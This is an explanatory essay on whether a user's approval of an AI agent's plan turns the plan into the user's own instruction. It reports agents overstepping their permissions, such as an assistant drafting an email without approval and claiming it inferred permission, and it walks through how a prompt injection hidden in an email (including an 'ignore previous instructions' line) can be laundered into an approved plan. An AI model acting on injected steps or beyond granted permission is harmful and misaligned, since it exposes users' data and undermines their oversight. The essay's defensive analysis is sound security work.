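# Does a user's approval of an AI agent's plan make the plan the user's own?

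## How an AI agent drafts a plan and a user approves it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending email, editing files or paying a bill. Before starting a longer task, an agent often drafts a plan, which is a list of the steps it proposes to take, and shows it to the user. The user reads or skims the plan and approves it by saying yes, and the agent then starts the task.

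Researchers and companies disagree about what the approval changes. Some treat the approved plan as the user's own instruction, which people and software can rely on as if the user had typed it. Others think the user has only permitted someone else's proposal. The difference matters in practice because the software that guards an agent often allows actions on a user's instruction that it would not allow based on text from other sources.

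### From a request to a plan

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs something from a person. In one example, a user asks an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorize the expense and file it in the company's system. If the system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it lacks the cap amount and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the user agrees, the agent updates its plan based on the policy and continues.

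An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine such models with ordinary software to run external tools. An email account or a payment service can be such a tool.

The model drafts the plan from all the information it has. The user's request is often a small part of that. Another part is the expense policy, which the user did not write and may never have read. Where neither settles a point, the model guesses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives "fix this bug" as an example of a request with too little detail to settle the hard cases. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it expects its models to fill in missing details when they work as agents, while carefully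 controlling side effects in the real world. A finished plan therefore combines the user's words, other people's words and the model's guesses, and a plain list of steps doesn't show which is which.

### Approving a plan and answering a permission prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a plan mode. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, the agent in this mode reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, while the software ordinarily blocks edits to the user's code. The agent then presents the plan with a menu that lets the user approve it and continue in "auto mode", approve it and review each edit by hand, or tell the agent to keep planning. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it before approving it.

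Both approval options accept the same plan, but the user's choice determines how much of the later work they see. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It blocks those that go beyond the request, target unrecognized systems, or appear to come from hostile text the agent has read. With manual review, the user sees every edit before it happens.

A permission prompt is a request to approve one action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In an earlier copy of its guide to the Claude browser extension, Anthropic said that the narrowest answer to such a prompt, "Allow this action", covered only that action, and that the agent would ask again before the next one. The user is considering a specific action that is about to happen. A plan describes future work in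 more general terms, and some of its details do not exist yet when the user approves it.

A task can take dozens of actions, and users who are prompted to approve each one sometimes stop paying attention. Anthropic therefore introduced plan mode so that users would judge the overall strategy instead of each step. Users seem to treat plans and permission prompts differently. They reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

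An agent may still ask for permission after the user approves its plan. In Anthropic's browser extension, the agent can act independently within the plan once the user clicks "Approve plan", but it still checks before sensitive actions such as downloading a file, and it is supposed to ask before departing from the plan. The extension's Cowork side panel has no plan to approve, and the agent asks before each action.

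Agents still commonly ask the user for approval, but permission prompts are becoming less common. Wang and colleagues found some form of approval during the work in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. Auto mode is now the built-in default for Claude Code sessions in the terminal, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A user who asks for a plan, approves it and continues in auto mode may not approve anything else until the work is done.

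### Prompt injection

The material an agent reads can contain a prompt injection, which is text that someone places in an email, a web page or a file so that an agent will follow it as an instruction. In Anthropic's example, an agent is searching an inbox, and one message tells it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten emails to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply. Language models have this weakness because they receive both the user's request and the stranger's email as text, and agents, as Michael and Roesner put it, "unavoidably conflate instructions and data".

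Developers have made prompt injection much harder. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Codex agent with automatic review, 5.83% succeeded. Successful prompt injection is therefore unusual with a current agent, though Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not guarantee protection.

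Wang and colleagues discuss a user who tells an agent to "read the file and follow its instructions". A request like this makes an attacker's job easier because it gives the agent permission to obey text that the user may not have checked. An attacker who can write in the file can add one more instruction to those already there, without needing a suspicious command to ignore earlier orders.

### Ten steps from a colleague's email

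Suppose that a user is organizing an event for customers and asks an agent to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email. The agent opens the email and drafts a plan:

1. Confirm the room booking.
2. Send the agenda to the four speakers.
3. Ask the speakers for their slides by Friday.
4. Order lunch for forty people.
5. Correct the start time on the event page.
6. Pay the deposit for the projector.
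7. Send the guest list to the events agency.
8. Put the speakers' arrival times in the shared calendar.
9. Draft a reminder to the guests.
10. Tell the colleague that everything is done.

The user looks it over and approves. Now take three versions of what lies behind step seven.

In the first version, the colleague asked for the list, the agency needs the names to check people in at the door, and the user wants it sent.

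In the second case, the colleague had written "get the agency the list", meaning the list of equipment to hire, but the agent thought it meant the guest list. This was an honest mistake by the agent, with no attack involved, and the user would have wanted the guests' names to stay inside the company.

In the third, the colleague had pasted a supplier's message at the bottom of the email, and an outsider had added a line to that message asking for the guest list to be sent to "the events agency", at an address the outsider controls. The agent treated the line as one more task on the list. Step seven is now an injected goal, meaning an aim that entered the plan through prompt injection and not from the user.

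In all three versions, the user sees the same plan, word for word, and presses the same button. A log of the session would record the same approval.

### What the yes might transfer

To say that the plan is now "the user's" can mean at least four things, and the three versions help to pull them apart.

The author of a step is whoever came up with it. Step seven was the colleague's idea in the first version, the agent's in the second and the outsider's in the third. Approval cannot change who thought of the step, but it may change whom the agent treats as the step's source from then on. This matters in systems that rank instructions by source. For example, OpenAI's models are supposed to follow a "chain of command" in which OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority, and the higher level wins in a conflict. Ranking step seven in such a system requires deciding whose instruction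 it is.

Authorization concerns whether the user permitted the step. In all three versions, the user told the agent to go ahead with a list that included it. Agents sometimes act without such explicit permission. When Michael and Roesner tried the Claude chatbot in the late spring of 2026, with a tool set to "Needs approval", it drafted an email without asking them. It later said that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

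Responsibility means having to answer for the result. Organizations can assign it by rule, whatever the user had in mind. Dartmouth's guidance, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, makes users at the university responsible for anything the agent does on their behalf, including the messages it sends and the purchases it makes. Claude Code has a mode that switches off permission prompts and safety checks. The first time users start this mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without those checks. People can be responsible for things they neither thought of nor noticed, so a rule like Dartmouth's doesn't settle whose idea a particular step in the plan was.

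Trusted status is the least familiar of the four. Some security systems give each piece of data an agent handles an integrity label, which is "trusted" if the data comes only from trusted sources and "untrusted" otherwise. Anything the agent derives from a mixture of the two is untrusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write this rule as **U** ⊔ **T** = **U**, where ⊔ means combining the labels. The ten-step plan draws on the user's trusted request and an untrusted email, so the plan is untrusted. The system requires the agent to ask the user before taking a consequential action, unless the decision to take it is based only on trusted data.

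The ten-item email comes from Kolluri and colleagues, who use it to show how often this can interrupt the user. If each item needs a consequential action, an agent that has read the untrusted email must ask the user ten times. Their own agent, Prudentia, can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which means changing its label from untrusted to trusted. The agent can then carry out all ten tasks without asking again. The user endorses the email itself, before the planning model sees its contents. Approval of a plan comes later and applies to something the agent has made from the email. Whether that approval should also change the label to trusted is a separate and harder question.

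Claude Code's auto mode has no such labels, but it also gives special weight to what the user says. Its classifier blocks certain destructive actions unless the user has asked for exactly that action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example of a force-push, a command that can overwrite the shared history of a software project. The user can authorize one by saying "force-push this branch", but not by saying "clean up the repo". When Claude Code itself sends actions to the classifier, it includes the user's messages but removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so that hostile text in them cannot influence the classifier directly. An approved plan doesn't fit neatly into this arrangement, because the user agreed to it but the agent wrote it, partly from the contents that were removed. If step seven had been a force-push, it is not obvious that approving the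 list should count as asking for one.

The dispute is mostly about authorship and trusted status. Hardly any of it depends on whether the user let the agent begin, though how far that permission extends is less clear. Rules can assign responsibility for the plan without settling these other questions. Authorship and trusted status are closely connected. If a security check depends on who gave an instruction, and step seven now counts as the user's, the check will apply less scrutiny to the outsider's version of that step, just as it does to the colleague's.

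There are three main views on whether approval makes a plan the user's own. The first is that it does, because only the user can say what the user wants, and they do so directly by approving the plan. The second is that approval can make an attacker's goal look like the user's, because a step the attacker injected is then treated as a user instruction even though it came from the attacker. The third is that approval covers only what the user understood when giving it, so it doesn't cover a step the user misread or overlooked.

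## The view that an approved plan is the user's own

On the first view, when the user in the event example approves the sentence "send the guest list to the events agency", it becomes the user's own instruction, just as if the user had typed it. The user saw a specific proposal, could have struck out any part of it, and told the agent to go ahead. People often adopt other people's words this way. A manager who signs a letter that an assistant drafted has sent her own letter, and if it promises a refund, the customer can expect to get one.

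On this view, once the user approves a plan, the agent and the software around it should treat each step as if the user had typed it, whether or not the user thought of it. An approved plan may even be a better guide to what the user wants than the original request, because "Work through the to-do list in this email" leaves open nearly everything that the ten steps spell out.

### Confirming intent and inferring it

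Wang and colleagues give the fullest argument for relying on the user's word, though they don't claim outright that an approved plan is the user's own. They examine how to judge whether an agent's action fits the user's intent, which here means what the user wants done, including limits the user never stated. A second model can infer the intent from the request and check each action against it, or the user can express it by writing rules, setting boundaries or approving what the agent proposes. Wang and colleagues consider the user's expression more fundamental, because intent can only originate in the human.

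Supporters of this view argue, in part, that requests are a poor standard to judge by. A checking model treats the request as the truth about what the user wants, so any vagueness in it affects every later judgment. Even a specific instruction, such as to delete all the temporary files in a project folder, may be safe or unsafe depending on how the user works.

Wang and colleagues argue that better models would not fully solve this, because some of the information is missing. The same question can have different right answers depending on who is asking and why. They cite experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which agents that could ask the user for clarification did up to 74% better on underspecified tasks than agents that could not.

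They also worry that text that fools the agent might fool the checking model too, since both are language models. They think direct expression is generally more reliable. If a user writes a rule that lets the agent read files in one project folder, ordinary software can test every request against it without guessing. A model deciding whether reading a system file is relevant to fixing a web application must guess at the user's setup and tolerance for risk.

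This last argument is much stronger for rules than for plans. Wang and colleagues count both writing a rule and approving an action as direct expression, but a user who writes a rule supplies its content, while a user who approves a plan only agrees to content the agent supplied. The agent still had to infer what the user wanted when it drafted the plan, and the approval step corrects a wrong inference only if the user notices it.

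The clarification experiments are similarly limited as evidence about plan approval. An agent that asks "which list did your colleague mean?" will get information it lacked, but an agent that shows the user its plan will get that information only if the user notices that step seven names the wrong list.

Still, the argument does show that when the user and a model disagree about what the user wants, the user should normally have the last word. If the user has read, understood and approved a plan, there is good reason to consider it the user's own, whoever drafted it.

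### What products do

The argument ends with an appeal to practice. Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 academic papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026 and counted how many included each of five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | How it works | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user limits which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | The agent pauses for the user's yes or no | 5 | 15 |
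| Policy specification | Someone writes rules for the agent's behavior | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labeling | People mark data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Software checks actions against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Large companies, startups and open-source projects built these products independently, and all kept people involved in security decisions. None used intent anchoring, which requires nothing from the user beyond the original request. Wang and colleagues call this a natural experiment and conclude that human participation is more reliable than any automated alternative now available.

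The survey's zero for intent anchoring is open to question because Claude Code, one of the 21 products, had a feature very close to it by the survey's cutoff. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates auto mode's launch to March 24, shortly before the cutoff, and quotes documentation in which a separate classifier "decides whether the action matches what you asked for".

Google's Chrome browser was not in the sample, but it has a similar check. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a User Alignment Critic, a separate model that vetoes actions that don't serve the user's stated goal. Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. The critic receives only a description of each proposed action, without the web content that might contain an attack. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the contents of web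 pages or files either. These designs weaken the argument that whatever fools the agent will also fool the checker, although a checker could still be fooled.

Even if the count were right, popularity would be weak evidence that approval captures what users want. Approval prompts are easy to build and explain, and they let a company say that the user agreed. Wang and colleagues suggest that intent anchoring had not been widely adopted because users may not see its benefits and may be annoyed when it blocks something they asked for, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested either explanation. Their survey relied on public documentation and included no user studies, so it shows which safeguards companies offer but not how well people use them.

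They also criticize the approval that products offer now. They say that frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines" and that the "always allow" option quietly widens what an agent may do. Their view that human participation is necessary supports treating the user as the authority on the plan, but their criticism of its current forms makes it harder to treat any particular click as an exercise of that authority.

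Anthropic, one of the surveyed companies, has since compared approval with an automated check. It hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them. Users reject permission prompts far less often than plans, so the result doesn't apply directly to plan approval. But it is strong evidence against inferring that a safeguard works because most products have it.

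The same system also supports the first view in one respect. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier treats anything the agent chooses as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation because the user never identified that job. If the user had named it, the classifier could allow the cancellation.

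Such a rule depends on the classifier correctly interpreting what the user said. In a test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

Chrome's agent also tries to get the user's permission, or asks the user to take over, before it makes a payment or sends a message. These companies have automated much of the checking, but permission still comes from the user.

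### Endorsement in Prudentia

Kolluri and colleagues give the user's approval a precise effect. When their agent Prudentia fetches an email, the software puts the untrusted text in a variable, a named placeholder that the planning model can pass to other tools without reading the text. The model can then keep acting without asking the user.

Some tasks can't be done this way. To work through a to-do list in an email, the model has to read the list, and it has two ways to do so:

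- **Without endorsement.** The text enters the model's context, which is all the material it is working from, and the context becomes untrusted for the rest of the task. Each later consequential action then needs the user's approval.
- **With endorsement.** The agent first asks the user to certify the text. If the user agrees, the text's label becomes **T** (trusted), so the context stays trusted too (**T** ⊔ **T** = **T**) and the agent can act on the text without asking again.

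If the agent will take *n* consequential actions after reading the text, endorsement replaces *n* questions with one, as it does with the ten-item email. Prudentia therefore instructs the model to request endorsement if it expects to take more than one such action. If it expects none, asking would waste the user's time. In one run, a user wanted summaries of some appointments and a password reset link, and the agent read the relevant text without endorsement and finished without asking anything.

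Once the user endorses the email, the system gives the colleague's list the same standing as the user's own request. This is a formal version of the view that an approved plan is the user's own, except that the user has endorsed the email rather than the plan.

A clear advantage of endorsing the plan instead of the email is that the user could see how the agent had interpreted the email before it acted. In the second version of the event example, the whole email was genuine, but the agent misread "the list". If the user had endorsed the email, the agent could have sent out the guest list without asking anything further. The plan would at least have shown the user the words "guest list" first.

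However, an attacker's text in the email may have shaped the plan, including the words the user reads when deciding whether to approve it. Robust endorsement is meant to prevent such problems by requiring that the data being judged cannot influence the check.

Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks involving banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They counted the interventions needed across the tasks that each agent completed:

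Human interventions = Σ *v*(τᵢ), summed over completed tasks

Here τᵢ is the sequence of actions the agent took on task *i*, and *v*(τᵢ) is the number of those actions that did not comply with the security policy and so needed a person's approval.

With OpenAI's GPT-5, a basic agent that asked before every consequential action needed 52.0 interventions on average over five runs of the benchmark. FIDES, an earlier agent that used security labels, needed 41.3, and Prudentia needed 7.3. Prudentia also completed more tasks than FIDES, 80.0% against 78.9%. With the smaller o4-mini model, Prudentia needed 19.2 interventions against 36.8 for FIDES, but completed fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%.

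The older GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. With it, Prudentia needed 23.8 interventions and FIDES only 7.8. This may be partly because Prudentia completed more tasks, since the count excludes interventions on failed tasks.

Endorsement accounts for only part of the improvement, because Prudentia's model also has the security policies in advance and tries to avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. The best evidence on endorsement comes from tasks in which the agent had to read untrusted text to decide what to do. Interventions on those tasks fell by a factor of up to 2.5, which Kolluri and colleagues attribute to the choice between early endorsement and later approval.

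No human users took part in these tests. The researchers measured interventions in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would approve the actions in every successful run. Their claim that no attack would succeed on AgentDojo also assumes that a person would recognize and stop a consequential action caused by a prompt injection. The system therefore relies on users to approve honest material and reject hostile material, but the experiments did not test whether they can.

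The results show how many questions an endorsement can save if the user is right to give it. Fewer questions might also help people focus on each one. But a mistaken endorsement of the to-do list could let through ten actions, rather than the one that a mistaken approval lets through. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the request to future work, but suggest that it should show the user where the data came from and whether the system trusts it.

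### The duty to read

Contract law offers a much older argument for the first view. Courts generally hold people who sign a document to its terms, even if someone else wrote it and they never read it. Lawyers call this the duty to read. The rule reflects the idea that a contract depends on what the parties outwardly say and do, which the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called "the agreement of two sets of external signs".

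In 1960, a US court quoted Holmes in a dispute over the word "chicken". A Swiss company had ordered chicken, expecting young birds for frying, and received older birds suitable for stewing. The company lost because it could not show that the contract used the word in the narrower sense.

Section 211 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US contract law by the American Law Institute, is a well-known statement of the rule for standard forms (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 202*). Under it, a person who signs a document, or shows agreement in some other way, adopts its terms if they have reason to believe that similar documents are regularly used for agreements of that kind, even if they don't know the individual terms. In one of the official illustrations, a customer who leaves a fur coat in storage and accepts a receipt with terms printed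 on it has agreed to those terms, whether or not they read them.

As an exception, a term is not part of the agreement if the other party has reason to believe that the signer would have refused had they known about it. The official comments compare the signer to a debtor who hands a creditor a check with the amount left blank but has not authorized an infinite sum. If a term is bizarre or oppressive, or defeats the main purpose of the deal, that can be evidence that the other party had reason to expect a refusal. The evidence is stronger if the term was hidden or the signer had no chance to read it. But courts rarely cite section 211, and it rarely helps the signer.

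The American Law Institute's newer restatement, on consumer contracts, distinguishes agreeing to a transaction from adopting its standard terms. In the text reproduced by The ALI Adviser, a contract can exist even if the consumer has not adopted some of those terms. Under a similar rule for agents, a user could approve a plan as a whole without adopting every step.

In the event example, the duty to read would make step seven the user's in the first version, where they wanted the list sent anyway. It would probably do the same in the second, because the agent had misread the email and had no particular reason to expect a refusal. The exception may not cover the third version, because it depends on what the other party to the agreement had reason to believe. The outsider who planted the step knew that the user would object but is not a party to the agreement, and the agent, which is supposed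 to be working for the user, may not have known that anything was wrong.

Plans also differ from standard forms. Customers who sign a form without reading it can take some comfort from the many others who have accepted the same terms. An agent writes a plan once, for one user, so nobody else has tried it out.

The analogy works best for liability and reliance. If the agent orders lunch for forty people and the caterer delivers it, the user's having only skimmed part of the plan is a poor reason not to pay. The caterer couldn't have known how carefully the user read the plan and needs to be able to rely on the order. An employer could also reasonably hold the user responsible for the cost.

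It gives much less support to the claim that the user wanted each step. The comments to section 211 acknowledge that customers ordinarily don't read or understand standard terms, and describe their agreement as "blanket assent" to a type of transaction. McCoy (2025) notes that courts commonly enforce such terms if the business gave reasonable notice and a chance to review them, even though these disclosures don't work. The emphasis on notice also encourages companies to protect themselves with conspicuous print. An agent's developer could use a prominent plan and an "approve" button in the same way. Other legal doctrines, such as ratification and informed consent, depend more on what the person knew.

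A court usually decides who should bear a loss after it has happened, while a security check has to allow or block the guest list before it leaves the company. For the security check, it matters whether the user wants the list to go to that address, and someone can be liable for sending it without having wanted to. A court can later strike a term from a contract, but it can't undo the disclosure of the guests' names to an outsider.

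## The view that approval can pass off an attacker's goal as the user's

If software treats an approved plan as the user's own instruction, it treats every step that way, including any step an outsider planted. In the third version of the event example, the outsider had no authority to order the agent to send out the guest list. But once the user has approved step seven, the order appears to come from the user, who does have that authority. Giving an injected goal the standing of a user instruction through approval is called laundering.

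People who worry about laundering accept that the user approved the plan, but they argue that approval doesn't change where step seven came from. Their argument draws on a branch of computer security that tracks the origin of data instead of trying to judge its content.

### Integrity labels

Ken Biba set out the idea in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. He was concerned with who could change information that others relied on, whereas earlier work on secure military computers had concentrated on who could read classified information. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many people can safely read it, but logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so tampering could do serious harm. He therefore gave programs and data an integrity level, separate from their level of secrecy.

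Biba also compared a direct attack to an assault with a knife and an indirect one to poison in someone's food. Prompt injection is an indirect attack, because the outsider only leaves text for the agent to read. To guard against indirect attacks, a system has to track where each piece of data came from and what it passed through.

Under one of Biba's rules, the low-water mark policy, a program that reads data of a lower level than its own drops to that level:

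il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

Here il(s) is the program's level before it reads the data, il(o) is the level of the data, and il′(s) is the program's level afterwards. The program can then change only things at its new level or below. Biba proved that information never gains integrity under this rule, however many programs pass it along. With only two levels, trusted and untrusted, the rule becomes **U** ⊔ **T** = **U**, which makes the ten-step plan untrusted before the user sees it. Even step ten, telling the colleague that everything is done, is untrusted, although the agent might have thought of it without the email.

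The label is the same in all three versions of the example because it records who could have influenced the plan, not whether anyone did. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, apply a similar test to text on a screen. They count a region of a web page as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays, regardless of who wrote the current text. Such a label doesn't show who wrote a step, and it can be correct even if nobody knows.

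### How an injected step gains the user's standing

Suppose that the software changes the plan's label to trusted when the user approves it. The outsider can then obtain the guest list as follows:

1. The agent reads the supplier's message, and the outsider's line shapes one step of the plan.
2. The agent words that step as part of the task, in the same style as the other nine.
3. The user approves the list.
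4. The software marks the plan as trusted.
5. When the agent is about to send the guest list, a security check compares this action with the approved plan, finds step seven and allows it.

The check in the last step correctly finds that the action matches the plan, but the outsider helped write that plan. The user's original request would have been a safer standard because the outsider had no part in it, though it is too vague to settle whether the guest list should be sent anywhere.

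The rewording also hides evidence. In the email, the outsider's line was inside a supplier's message at the bottom, where a careful reader might have wondered why a supplier was asking for guests' names. The plan lists it between the deposit for the projector and the speakers' arrival times, and leaves out the outsider's address.

The software's designer decides whether the label changes, and Prudentia relabels only the email. But approval can pass off an attacker's goal as the user's even without labels. If a second model judges each action by whether it fits the approved plan, it is already treating the plan as a user instruction.

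*Trident* (2026), which presents a security design of the same name, describes a case very close to the event example. A manager forwards a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to do what the email asks. Someone has added a line asking for the attendee list, with dietary and access needs, to be sent to an outside address. The line reads like another request from the caterer. If the agent reads the email directly, nothing outside the model can determine how much of the resulting plan came from that line.

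Researchers have already got planted steps into the plans of web agents, as Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, report.

*Trident* tests Progent, an earlier defense that relies on approved rules instead of an approved plan. In Progent, a language model writes a list of permissions based on the user's request and updates it as the agent reads new material. An injection in that material can therefore widen the permissions. The researchers approved every update automatically, and attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of attacked runs, depending on the model.

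Many of these attacks would have failed if a person had rejected every request that named the attacker's target, such as the attacker's bank account. But in 5.8% to 11.9% of attacked runs, the attack succeeded without any such request because the agent already had a permission that covered the harmful action. Some of those permissions may have been in Progent's original list, so some cases may not have involved laundering. Still, the result shows how a careful user can approve a general permission without ever seeing the specific action it allows.

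### A plan that the agent reads again later

An agent may save an approved plan to a file to continue the work another day. In the later session, the plan is a document in the user's own folder, perhaps with a note that the user approved it. If the software trusts the user's files, it now trusts step seven from the start. The agent may no longer read the email that led to step seven, so a check on the new session's sources would find nothing suspicious.

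*Trident* blocks this route by treating anything that earlier agent tasks wrote as untrusted at the start of a new task. It also tracks less obvious effects during a task. For example, if the agent makes a payment and the amount came from an untrusted invoice, the resulting account balance is untrusted too. The shared calendar in the event example would need similar care, because in step eight the agent copies arrival times into it from outside sources.

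This rule inconveniences honest users. Even if a user checks a plan line by line, the agent will treat it as untrusted again by the next day and may have to repeat questions the user has already answered.

SA-CUA, the agent that Seip and colleagues built, trusts files that the surrounding software has recorded as created by the user. That is reasonable for notes the user typed. It is less clear what the record should show if the agent drafted a plan and the user changed two words and saved it. If the draft contained an outsider's step, treating the whole file as the user's would make the agent trust that step.

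### When changing a label is safe

A system that never raised a label would soon be useless. Biba complained that his low-water mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior". A program could lose access to the things it needed to change just by reading less trusted data, and the only remedy was to restart it. An agent that replans after everything it reads has the same problem. According to *Trident*, the agent's work would stall within a few steps if each new action inherited the labels of everything it had seen.

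Some form of endorsement has to be legitimate. Researchers found a way to distinguish it from laundering while working on a related problem, the release of secrets. A password checker has to reveal something about the password, since even "wrong password" rules out one guess. In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed that such releases should be robust, meaning that an attacker can't affect what the program releases or whether it releases anything.

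*Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) describes a "laundering attack" on the password checker. An attacker gives the checker some other secret in place of a stored password, then submits a guess. The checker reveals whether the two match, as it was designed to, but this releases information that nobody meant it to release.

They also added endorsement to their programming language, with a similar rule that rejects a program if untrusted data controls whether an endorsement takes place. They define what the remaining endorsements may do by supposing that each endorsed value could be anything. An endorsement is acceptable if the security policy doesn't depend on the value. For instance, a company that sells information may not care which of two items a customer picks, as long as the customer pays.

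The user in the event example might equally not care which of three caterers supplies the lunch, and could let an untrusted email decide. But the user does care who receives the guest list, and letting the email choose the recipient would be safe only if they were willing to send it to any address in the world.

For values that do matter, Seip and colleagues describe robust endorsement as a check in which the data can affect only whether it matches an expectation, not the expectation itself or the procedure that compares the two. They point out that asking a second language model fails this test. If the model has to judge whether a piece of software is the right one, an attacker can give the software a name that contains an argument for installing it.

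A user who reads a plan can be in the same position as that second model. Suppose the user has never heard of an events agency. Step seven still looks reasonable, because the other steps are ordinary event chores and an agency might well need a guest list. But these reasons come from the plan, which the outsider helped to shape. If the plan also explained that the agency needs the names to check guests in at the door, the user would feel better informed but would still have no independent evidence. Approval on these grounds is not robust endorsement, even if the user reads every word.

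### Endorsement in the LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, build a related restriction into the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Each value in a program has a label. The program's current position also has a label, which reflects the data that led the program there. If the program reaches a line only because an untrusted value was "true", its position is labeled untrusted.

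An endorsement asks for a new integrity label, but the result also depends on the position:

integrity of the result = integrity of the position ⊔ integrity requested

At a trusted position, a request to label data "trusted" succeeds, because **T** ⊔ **T** = **T**. At an untrusted position, the same request gives **U** ⊔ **T** = **U**, so the data stays untrusted. Garby and colleagues demonstrate this with a short program that branches on an untrusted value and tries to endorse some data inside the branch. The endorsement "launders nothing", as they put it, and the data keeps its old label.

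The calculus doesn't include a human user, but a programmer could write approval as a branch that endorses the plan if the user accepts it. The result would then depend on how the programmer labels the user's answer. If the plan's text persuaded the user, the answer depends on untrusted data, so the endorsement should have no effect. There is a better case for trusting the answer if the user relied on what they already knew. The software receives only a click in both cases, so it can't apply the rule correctly without more information about how the user decided.

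The rule also has a gap, because it limits each endorsement separately and an attacker may benefit from a series of them. If the user endorses the colleague's email at the start, the agent's position remains trusted when it reads the email and writes the plan. Any later endorsement then has its full effect, even though the outsider's line influenced what the agent was doing.

Garby and colleagues therefore offer a version of endorsement that leaves a permanent mark, E, on the data. The mark distinguishes data that is trusted because someone endorsed it from data that was trusted all along. The program stops if anyone tries to endorse marked data again. If approved plans carried such a mark, a later security check could distinguish step seven from an instruction that the user had typed. The check could then allow a step that the user had only approved to create a calendar entry, but not to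 make a payment.

They have machine-checked proofs that endorsement cannot make the language leak secrets, apart from what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes. They have no comparable theorem for integrity, and they leave a precise definition of robust endorsement in their setting to future work.

Tests of the agent Randori show that endorsement can be useful without making attacks much easier. Across three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, Randori failed to resist the attack in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In runs without attacks, Randori with Qwen3.7-plus completed 36 of 48 when endorsement was available and 30 when it was not. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 with endorsement and 26 without. No attack succeeded against these two models, with or without endorsement.

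In these tests, the agent's planning model decided what to endorse before reading any outside data. One task was to pay a bill described in a file. The account number could be almost anything, so a short list of acceptable values would not have helped. Garby and colleagues argue that the endorsement is legitimate because the user chose to rely on the file for the payment details by asking the agent to pay the bill in it, and the endorsement only records that trust.

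This reasoning helps with the first version of the event example. The user asked the agent to carry out the colleague's list, so an item on that list has some claim to the user's authority even before the user approves the plan. The same trust is much harder to extend to an outsider's line in a supplier's message that the colleague happened to paste below the list.

### Planning without reading the outside text

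Another way to prevent laundering is to keep outside text away from the model that writes the plan. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A separate, quarantined model reads that text and extracts information from it. The quarantined model has no tools, so it can't send an email or make a payment even if an injection fools it.

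The CaMeL defense builds on this pattern. Its privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before the system reads any outside data. As the program runs, a quarantined model supplies details such as dates or names, and a policy blocks sensitive actions that rely on untrusted details. The plan is trusted from the start because only the user's request shaped it, so approving it cannot pass off an attacker's goal as the user's.

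But an agent can't write the ten-step plan this way, because the ten steps are in the email. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, to study cases like this. In 43 of them, outside content determines part of the plan. When CaMeL ran these tasks with GPT-4.1, no attack succeeded, but it completed only 7.4% of the runs that contained no attack, and 116 of all 1,215 runs. In another 574 runs, its policy blocked an action that contained nothing from the attacker, because the action depended on untrusted data.

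Trident lets outside text influence the plan in small, measured amounts. Its planner cannot read the caterer's email, but it can query a quarantined model that must choose from a fixed set of answers. Asking whether the email contains an invoice reveals one bit, and asking which of three known vendors sent it reveals log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The administrator sets two budgets in advance, β for these answers and σ for signals such as whether an action succeeded. With everything else held fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of actions and replies.

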